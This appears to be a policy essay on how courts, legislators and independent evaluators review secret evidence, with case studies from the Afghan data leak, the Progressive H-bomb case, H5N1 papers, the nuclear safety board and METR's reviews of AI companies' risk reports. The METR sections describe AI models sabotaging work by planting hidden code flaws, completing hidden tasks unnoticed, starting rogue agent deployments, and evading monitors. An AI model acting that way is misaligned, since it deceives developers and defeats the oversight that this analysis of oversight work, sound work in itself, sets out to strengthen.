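In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It appeared to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because their work with British forces had put them in danger, but it also contained hidden data from more than 18,500 other applications. In August 2023 part of the spreadsheet appeared on Facebook, and the ministry asked the High Court to ban publication.

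The judge went further than the ministry had asked and granted a "super-injunction" on 1 September 2023, which made it illegal to reveal the leak or the order itself. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) summarises what followed. Martin Chamberlain, the judge who took over the case, kept the order in force because the ministry feared that the Taliban would look for the list and kill people on it, but he warned that the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum". News organisations that knew of the leak could argue against the order at private hearings, and special advocates represented them when the court excluded them.

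In spring 2024 Chamberlain had a ministry witness answer questions from both groups of lawyers. He concluded that the order was probably protecting the Afghans whom Britain planned to relocate, though there was a significant chance that it was endangering some of them. He also concluded that it was probably harming the larger group who would stay behind. By then the government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people, at a cost of several billion pounds. Chamberlain ordered an end to the secrecy, but the Court of Appeal restored it in July 2024.

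Parliament had voted on none of this. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a minister accepted that only John Healey, as Labour's defence spokesman, had been told while in opposition. Healey became defence secretary after the July 2024 election. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 15th July 2025* (2025) records him telling the Commons that other members of the new Cabinet had learned of the leak only on taking office. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members routinely read highly classified material, found out when the order ended, according to The Independent. In its *Press Notice* (2025) that July, the committee asked why government lawyers had told the Court of Appeal that they could not share the material with it. The committee holds that neither classification nor sensitivity is a ground for withholding information from it. It later announced an inquiry.

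The order ended on 15 July 2025 because Paul Rimmer, a retired official whom the government had asked to reassess the danger, concluded that the list was unlikely to add much to what the Taliban already knew. The Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), a House of Commons report, accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified but said it had lasted far too long. The campaign group AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) notes that the committee did not treat Rimmer's review as conclusive either. Only one of the sources Rimmer spoke to in secret had given a materially different picture, whereas the committee, which could ask openly, heard from many more people who described continuing attacks. Secrecy had therefore limited the evidence both for and against the need for secrecy.

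It also made spending hard to track. The ministry put the cost of a secret relocation scheme for people on the list at about £850 million, but the National Audit Office could not confirm the figure because the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach* quotes the Defence Committee's conclusion that "limited democratic, audit or public scrutiny" had helped to shape the response. The Defence Committee wants published rules on when a government may seek such an order, including the minimum that Parliament must be told. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, wants formal arrangements to check sensitive defence costs. These rules would matter beyond defence, because a government that discovered a dangerous ability in a widely used AI model might also seek a secrecy order while it arranged a fix.

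### Norway's inspectors

Most of these legislators depended on the agencies to decide what to show them. Norway's EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security, can look for itself. Parliament set it up in the mid-1990s, when an official inquiry was uncovering decades of illegal surveillance of left-wing Norwegians. Parliament elects its seven members, who cannot be sitting MPs.

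The committee can enter the services' premises and demand access to their records. Its staff, who include lawyers and technologists, prepare for regular inspections by searching the services' computer systems directly, so they can find things the services did not think to mention or preferred not to. In 2019 the committee reported that the Police Security Service had unlawfully collected and stored large amounts of information about Norwegians' air travel. For AI tests, the equivalent would be searching a company's record of every test run, which could turn up a bad result missing from the safety report.

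The foreign intelligence service can withhold particularly sensitive information from the committee, such as the identities of some sources. The committee mostly examines what the services have already done, and it cannot order them to stop an activity. Its reports to parliament must be unclassified, and the services decide which of their information is classified. But if the committee thinks parliament ought to know something classified, it can say publicly that such information exists, and parliament can then decide whether to ask for it.

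## How have outsiders checked dangerous technical secrets before?

Most secrets that courts and legislatures review concern what officials did or whom they paid. To judge a technical secret, an overseer needs the expertise to tell whether the information is dangerous and whether it is still secret. The United States has faced this problem with a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, two papers on bird flu, and the safety of nuclear weapons plants.

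### An article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and touring weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. He wanted to show that any government could do the same, and that secrecy therefore mainly kept Americans out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

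The editors sent drafts to outside readers. One copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print the article and passed it to the Energy Department. The editors then asked the department to fact-check their final version. Officials said about a fifth of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

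The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Unlike the general classification rules, the Act arguably covered ideas that a journalist had pieced together from public sources. A similar law for AI would cover a company's own test results.

### Who accepted a clearance

Both sides submitted evidence in sworn written statements. Judge Robert Warren sealed the sensitive ones and allowed the release of edited versions. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the sealed filings. Morland and his two editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, refused them because they would have had to sign an agreement that would have stopped them from publishing the article. Their lawyers could not tell them what the sealed filings contained. According to the First Amendment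 Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, there was also a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

Two physicists from Argonne, a government-funded laboratory, also obtained clearances to help the defence. They and two colleagues had reviewed Morland's draft before the lawsuit. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall in *Born Secret* that they could see that the ideas were plausible and that the draft contained errors, but could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real warhead. The defence's strongest witness was Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory who already had access to the secrets.

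The magazine therefore depended on people whom its opponent employed, funded or cleared. DeVolpi and colleagues say the Energy Department helped them get their clearances and made special arrangements to store the documents near them. But a department willing to do anything to win could have been slower to help.

### A judge between two groups of physicists

The government's best witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs. He swore that published sources did not reveal the design Morland described. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin appoint its own panel of experts. Judge Warren refused, explaining in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that a panel "would merely proliferate the opinions of experts". He decided the technical question from the written statements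 and the lawyers' arguments, without hearing the physicists question each other's claims.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with a large industrial base could build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country some time. He granted an injunction, citing a "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

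The asymmetry is real, as it is for a leaked pathogen protocol, but it can justify suppressing almost anything about a sufficiently terrible weapon unless someone also estimates how much publication would raise the risk. If foreign scientists already knew the principles, the article would have added almost no risk. In 1979 the physicists disagreed mainly about how much it would add, and a neutral panel could have examined that question. Testers face the same question when they ask how much an AI model adds to what an attacker can already find.

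Kidder and Bethe tried to settle their disagreement themselves in ten letters, some of them formerly classified, which Morland (2002) published in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his statement without seeing all the relevant evidence. He sent Bethe published articles suggesting that Soviet, Japanese and other scientists understood the crucial principle that X-rays from an atomic explosion can compress the fusion fuel. Bethe replied that a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to connect the articles. He pointed out that France's capable physicists had taken most of a decade to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and he worried that countries such as South Africa and Argentina might get there faster with Morland's help.

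Both sides used the mosaic argument. The government argued that Morland had made harmless pieces of information dangerous by combining them, while Kidder argued that foreign scientists had probably combined them already.

One of Kidder's exhibits was a secret 1977 letter in which Livermore's classification officer warned the Energy Department that German fusion scientists knew the principle. Duane Sewell, a department official who had given a sworn statement for the government, was supposed to show it to Bethe. Bethe reported that the exhibit was missing, and it is unclear when he read it. Kidder believed Bethe conceded the point in his last letter, a cryptic handwritten note. Their correspondence never reached the judge.

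### The offer of mediation

Warren offered the two sides a way to settle out of court. Each side would nominate weapons scientists and media representatives. Warren would choose two of each and find a lawyer or retired judge to chair the panel. After getting clearances, the five would meet both sides and report within ten days on which passages to cut. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court, arguing that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, including genetic engineering.

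Warren thought the magazine could make its case against secrecy without the technical details. Some sympathetic scientists, including DeVolpi and colleagues, had also originally thought that Morland could make his point with much less specific comments about the bomb. But the editors believed the Constitution gave them a right to publish and did not oblige them to negotiate over it. They refused mediation, and the injunction took effect.

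The magazine reasonably feared that mediation would make official approval a normal step before publication. But refusing mediation left the decision with a judge who had turned down expert help. AI evaluators and companies could avoid this choice by agreeing in advance on who will settle disputes over redactions. Mediators are more useful before the two sides go to court and before outsiders know which passages are in dispute.

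### How the secret got out

The lawsuit revealed part of the secret. Before it began, nobody without access to classified information could know whether Morland had guessed correctly. The government's witnesses then swore, partly in public, that the article described the design of American weapons. In a sealed memorandum, the government's lawyers admitted that bringing the case had confirmed the article was essentially correct.

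The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain about this breach. His staff sent the letter for comment to the Energy Department, the organisation it criticised, which in effect let the department decide who could read it. The department classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley published it anyway.

An AI company could confirm a secret in a similar way. Suppose a blogger speculates that a particular technique makes a model useful for planning cyberattacks, and the company that built the model demands that the blogger remove only the paragraph about it. Anyone who hears of the demand will suspect that the technique works.

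A researcher for the ACLU found a larger leak in the public section of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. The government had declassified two old weapons reports by mistake, and they had been there for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them contained all three principles central to the case. Warren heard arguments behind closed doors in June and kept the injunction. His second opinion, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), holds that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. The ruling may be sound as law, but nobody knew whether the injunction could still serve its purpose of keeping the ideas from foreign governments.

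An appeal court heard the case in September. On the 16th, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter to a senator from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own design as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in November. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful or whether information can be born secret.

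The cleared scientists then came under suspicion. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that Energy Department officials had seen similarities between Hansen's letter and the sealed filings, which a few laboratory experts had read while helping the defence. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearances, looked for these similarities and found none. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. By then the government had said that some of its sealed filings were more sensitive than the article. It had produced a more dangerous set of papers while trying to protect one secret, and had shown them to more people. Experts who check secret AI results for a critic would need protection against unfounded accusations, such as a log of who has read what, before they begin.

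In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) argues that events proved the government wrong, because after more than two decades the number of countries acknowledging that they had hydrogen bombs had not grown. North Korea claimed to have tested one in 2017. Neither fact is much evidence of the article's effect, since a country also needs nuclear material and a large industry to build the bomb.

### Two papers on bird flu

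In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the papers went to a standing committee of experts rather than a judge.

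The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that others might misuse. In December 2011 the board, which had no power to order cuts, advised the journals to publish the general findings without the key details. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the board objected to the methods sections, which explained how to produce the altered viruses.

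Its advice also depended on someone giving the full text to the scientists who might need it, those watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses and those testing vaccines, while keeping it from everyone else. No system for doing this existed.

One reason was that American policy since 1985 had been either to classify federally funded basic research or to leave it unrestricted. Classifying the papers would have limited them to people with clearances, but many of the people who needed them were virologists and health officials in other countries. A US agency that held the full papers unclassified might have had to release them to anyone who filed a freedom of information request. Sending the details abroad privately could also break export controls, which usually exempt published research. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper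 to *Science*.

There was also no agreed way to choose the readers. The viruses originally came from countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, whose governments had an obvious claim to see research on them. A list of approved readers drawn up in Washington would have been hard to defend to those governments. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, officials and others to discuss the papers. The group concluded that nobody could set up restricted access quickly enough, given the differences between national laws, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

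### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further revision.

The members had new evidence, including clearer descriptions of the experiments, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and relevant security information, according to the agency's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). The board concluded that the revised papers did not appear to offer information that would "immediately enable misuse". Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought members had come to understand the work's value for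 public health because he could explain how few mutations the circulating viruses needed to spread between mammals.

That argument supports publication because health officials can look for the mutations, but it also means that an attacker would have less work to do. The public could not judge how the board had weighed the benefit against the risk, because the unpublished data and the security information stayed private. In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the NIH had arranged the meeting to favour publication and that too many of the invited speakers had an interest in the outcome. The NIH rejected the accusation, but it had paid for the research and would have been wiser to let someone else choose the speakers.

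The lack of a restricted channel probably also affected the vote. In December the board could recommend sharing the methods only with scientists who needed them, because it believed someone would create such a channel. By March it was clear that this would not happen soon, so members had to choose between publishing the methods for everyone and withholding them from those scientists. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board saw an urgent need for better ways to communicate such research.

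The board's advice went to the NIH director and the health secretary, who accepted it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013) dates a new US policy on overseeing such research to 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting. The policy was meant to catch risky projects before a finished paper reached a journal.

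The Frontier Model Forum's proposal to share some biological test results only within trusted networks has the same gap. Someone must keep the full version, decide who may read it, respond to people who are refused access, and have a legal basis for withholding a file that is not classified. These arrangements would be far easier to settle before a model does alarmingly well on a test.

### Inspectors at the weapons plants

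The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at US defense nuclear sites, whether or not anyone is trying to publish a secret. Congress created it in 1988, after serious safety problems came to light at ageing plants where the Energy Department had been regulating itself. Its sites include Los Alamos, Hanford in Washington state, and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes it as the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites.

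The president nominates the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), and the Senate confirms them. According to DNFSB, members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Technical staff with clearances do most of the work. Some, called resident inspectors, work full time at the main sites, where they walk through the buildings, attend meetings and read internal documents. The board publishes their short weekly reports, which cover events such as equipment failures and leaks of radioactive material.

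For more serious problems, the board's members can send a formal recommendation to the energy secretary. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The board sends a draft to the secretary for comment.
2. It publishes the final recommendation, leaving out any classified information.
3. The secretary must state publicly, normally within 45 days, whether the department accepts or rejects it.
4. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

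The board cannot fine the department or close a building, and the department does not have to follow its recommendations, as the trade publication Weapons Complex Monitor notes. But a secretary who rejects a recommendation has to do so publicly, under their own name. The board can also describe a safety problem without revealing how a weapon works, so the public can usually follow the dispute. An AI evaluator could similarly have the right to publish a recommendation and require a reply from the company's chief executive.

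### The 2018 order and Congress's reply

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited what the board could see. It focused the board's role on protecting people outside the sites' boundaries, which excluded much of the risk to workers. It also put many less hazardous facilities beyond the board's normal access, let officials withhold documents about pending decisions, and made contractors go through the department when dealing with the board. The department said the order updated and clarified each side's responsibilities. The board objected that the order conflicted with the law and held public hearings on it.

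The department had a fair point about unfinished decisions, since staff may write less frankly if they expect an overseer to read every draft. But an overseer who sees only final decisions learns of mistakes only after they have become harder to correct. The department was also setting the limits of its own inspection, which is a bad arrangement even if each limit sounds reasonable.

Congress settled the matter in December 2019, when it passed the defence authorisation act for 2020. The act requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. The secretary may refuse only people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties. The act also states that the board's job includes protecting workers. The department rewrote its order in 2020.

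The board won because it already had a statute and allies in Congress, and because its staff had noticed the restrictions and could complain openly. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a contract would be in a weaker position if a company narrowed the terms, and might need the company's permission to tell anyone.

### A board with one member

The board has since lost much of its authority, though its access has not changed. It needs three members for a quorum. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that it lost its quorum in October 2023. It regained a quorum the following year, after the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), only two members remained in January 2025 after the former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, finished his second term on 18 October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending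 agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027.

The 2020 law that secured the board's access also made it easier for the board to lose members. GAO notes that the law stops members from serving past the end of their terms in most cases. Weapons Complex Monitor explains that Summers could have stayed on to preserve a quorum, but the board no longer had one.

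After losing its quorum, the board could still issue formal recommendations, but The Spokesman-Review reported that this power would end by January 2026 unless new members arrived. After that, the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice. The board's website had announced no new member by April 2026, so the power appears to have lapsed. The inspectors and other staff remain. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes the board's continuing work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, including a report it sent to the department in October 2025.

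The board can therefore still investigate, but it has apparently lost its strongest way of requiring an answer. A president who dislikes an overseer may be able to weaken it nearly as much by leaving seats empty as by abolishing it or denying it information. Some of the board's troubles were internal, since GAO's report also cites earlier assessments that attributed a decline in its effectiveness to poor relations among its members. A law creating an AI overseer could let members stay until the Senate confirms a successor, or let the staff director issue recommendations when there is no quorum.

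### Who chose, who controlled and what the public got

| | Hydrogen bomb article | Bird flu papers | Nuclear weapons plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts? | Each side chose its own, and the judge declined to appoint any | The government appointed the board, and the NIH ran its meetings | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who controlled access? | The Energy Department granted clearances and the judge sealed filings | The authors, journals and NIH held the full papers, with no system for restricted sharing | The Energy Department, but the law now requires it to give the board access |
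| What did the public receive? | Edited filings during the case, then the whole article | The votes and main reasons, then both papers in full | Weekly reports, recommendations and the secretary's replies, without classified details |

The safety board has the best arrangement for choosing experts, at least while its seats are full, because the Energy Department does not appoint the people who inspect it. An AI company that chooses its own embedded evaluators has more control over who checks it. The bomb case has one advantage over both boards, because the critics could pick experts who agreed with them. Kidder would probably not have been chosen for a government panel, yet he gave the government's witnesses their most serious challenge.

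The safety board also had an easier job informing the public. It can report that a fire alarm failed in a plutonium building without helping anyone make a bomb, whereas the article and the flu papers contained the disputed details. Much of what an AI overseer would check could likewise go in a regular public report, such as whether testers spent enough time on elicitation or whether the company added a safeguard it had promised. But a scientist who wants to repeat a biological weapons test of an AI model would still need the tasks, as the flu researchers needed the methods.

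## What happens when evaluators see a company's evidence but cannot publish it?

A statute guarantees access for the inspectors at American nuclear weapons plants, but outside evaluators of AI companies mostly rely on agreements with the companies, which can refuse terms they dislike. The fullest public record of how these arrangements work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Since October 2025 it has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR read nonpublic material for each review, and its freedom to write about that material varied.

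### Four tests for a redaction

The earliest reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, plant a hidden flaw in code to help a future model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without its redactions. In March 2026 came METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6. As in the pilot, METR put the redactions through four tests:

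- **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reason the company gave in public?
- **Balance:** do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do any of the cuts bear on a point where METR substantially disagrees with the company?

Anthropic had cut five passages and explained each cut in a footnote. Four footnotes gave intellectual property as the reason. METR accepted that label overall, although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth footnote gave public safety as the reason, which METR thought should have been "public safety and operational security". On balance, METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the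 public much more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The cuts had little influence on METR's conclusions.

The correction to the fifth label is small, but only someone who had read the passage could have made it. California's law leaves developers to justify their own redactions, so having a second reader is an improvement.

However, the materiality test only covers cuts that matter to a disagreement. If a secret passage had persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic, cutting it would pass the test, although the public would have just as much reason to want to see it. METR's separate statement that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions is more useful because it covers such cases.

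### What the five redactions did not cover

Much of the private evidence was not in Anthropic's report. METR sent the company more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its review. METR initially lacked information about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power, and listed this as a significant problem. After Anthropic privately described the results of an automated scan for such rewards and a human check of those results, METR downgraded the problem to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments.

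In another private exchange, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological flaws. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, and the published score was probably too high. This left METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

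METR told readers about its private exchanges with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic's report should have included each piece of information shared in them. A reviewer can see a redaction and assess it, but nothing in the report shows that a fact was left out if the company mentioned it only in private correspondence.

METR's next review shows that a reviewer with access can check a company's reasoning as well as its facts. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR noted in its updated review that Anthropic had given it a confidential supplement that included the survey's questions. In May, METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had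 counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence such as its own tests of the model. On the evidence in the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published a review of each version and advised readers to use the review of the original.

### Four companies in one report

Between February and March 2026 METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in May. It was assessing whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the evidence moved:

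1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval.

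METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

Any company could leave the exercise without METR disclosing that it had taken part, until the company had approved some of its private information for publication. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started and left. The company with the worst results has the most reason to leave, so if METR repeats the exercise on these terms, the published results could look better than the full set.

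METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. By its own account, the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and most readers would not know those details had existed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It said openly that it did this because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Unlike a court, it has to worry that they will stop inviting it.

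### Access like an employee's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gave evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio's terms may therefore matter more than METR's for tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

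Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms. The review assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither and prompted only minor changes.

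The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of its safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

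Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, as the review's redaction statement accurately records. But important evidence was still missing from public view, because Anthropic had removed it from its own report before METR wrote the review. Anthropic may well have had good reason, since examples of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitors. A reader who checked only the redaction statement, however, would think that all the important evidence was public. A better statement would also cover redactions to the evidence the evaluator relied on.

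### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR study published on 5 November 2026 asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that its access was unprecedented and included measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

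Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, and it reported the cancellation. The nuclear safety board's statute would have let the board insist on such a check. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

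METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one, and a minority of the team disagreed with the main estimate.

The published part of the case rests on a single scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

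| Analysis | Growth after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out the largest sources of doubt. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

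METR's guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If both central figures are right, the company is moving at twice its old pace, and without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times that old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It was much less sure about the 80%, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher can write code twelve times faster and still wait weeks for a training run.

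### What readers could not check

METR opened the assessment with a redaction statement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Some of the missing material was hard to describe without giving it away, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it had seen but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, readers learned that METR had found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, but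 not what it had examined to reach that view.

In March, METR applied four tests to a company's cuts to its own report. The same tests can be applied to Anthropic's cuts to METR's report.

| Test | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | METR's assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | METR broadly agreed, with one label to amend | METR quoted Anthropic's reason without endorsing it |
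| Balance | Reasonable, though part of one passage could be public | Readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" |
| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Great influence on METR's conclusions |

By these tests, the public lost far more from the November redactions. Whether they were also unjustified depends on how much harm publishing the evidence would have done, which only Anthropic and METR can judge. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

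The table is still useful because a reader who knows that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress can ask for those estimates specifically. A House of Commons committee has since asked for the full text.

Mowshowitz understood METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The published benchmark analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's overall judgement from about 1.3 to 3, so the redacted evidence does not seem to have narrowed the uncertainty much. It probably mattered more to METR's view of the cause. Outside critics would be most useful for ambiguous evidence like this, because they might favour an interpretation that METR and Anthropic had both dismissed.

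Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal capacity for publishing such evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An auditor can usually check a company against an accepted standard, but the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict therefore asks readers to trust a series of scientific judgement calls. Cotra argued that publishing the evidence would let companies learn from one another's safety practices, bring in scientists who do not profit from faster progress, and let outsiders tell good evaluators from ones friendly to the companies. Cotra accepted that some redactions to protect intellectual property were unavoidable. METR had recently published an investigation with an appendix on its methods but without the prompts it had used.

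### Two accounts of the same speed-up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave less detail in its public version than in its private one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Brinsa, the public version described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

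The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean that the figure was 1.5, or that Anthropic was sure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

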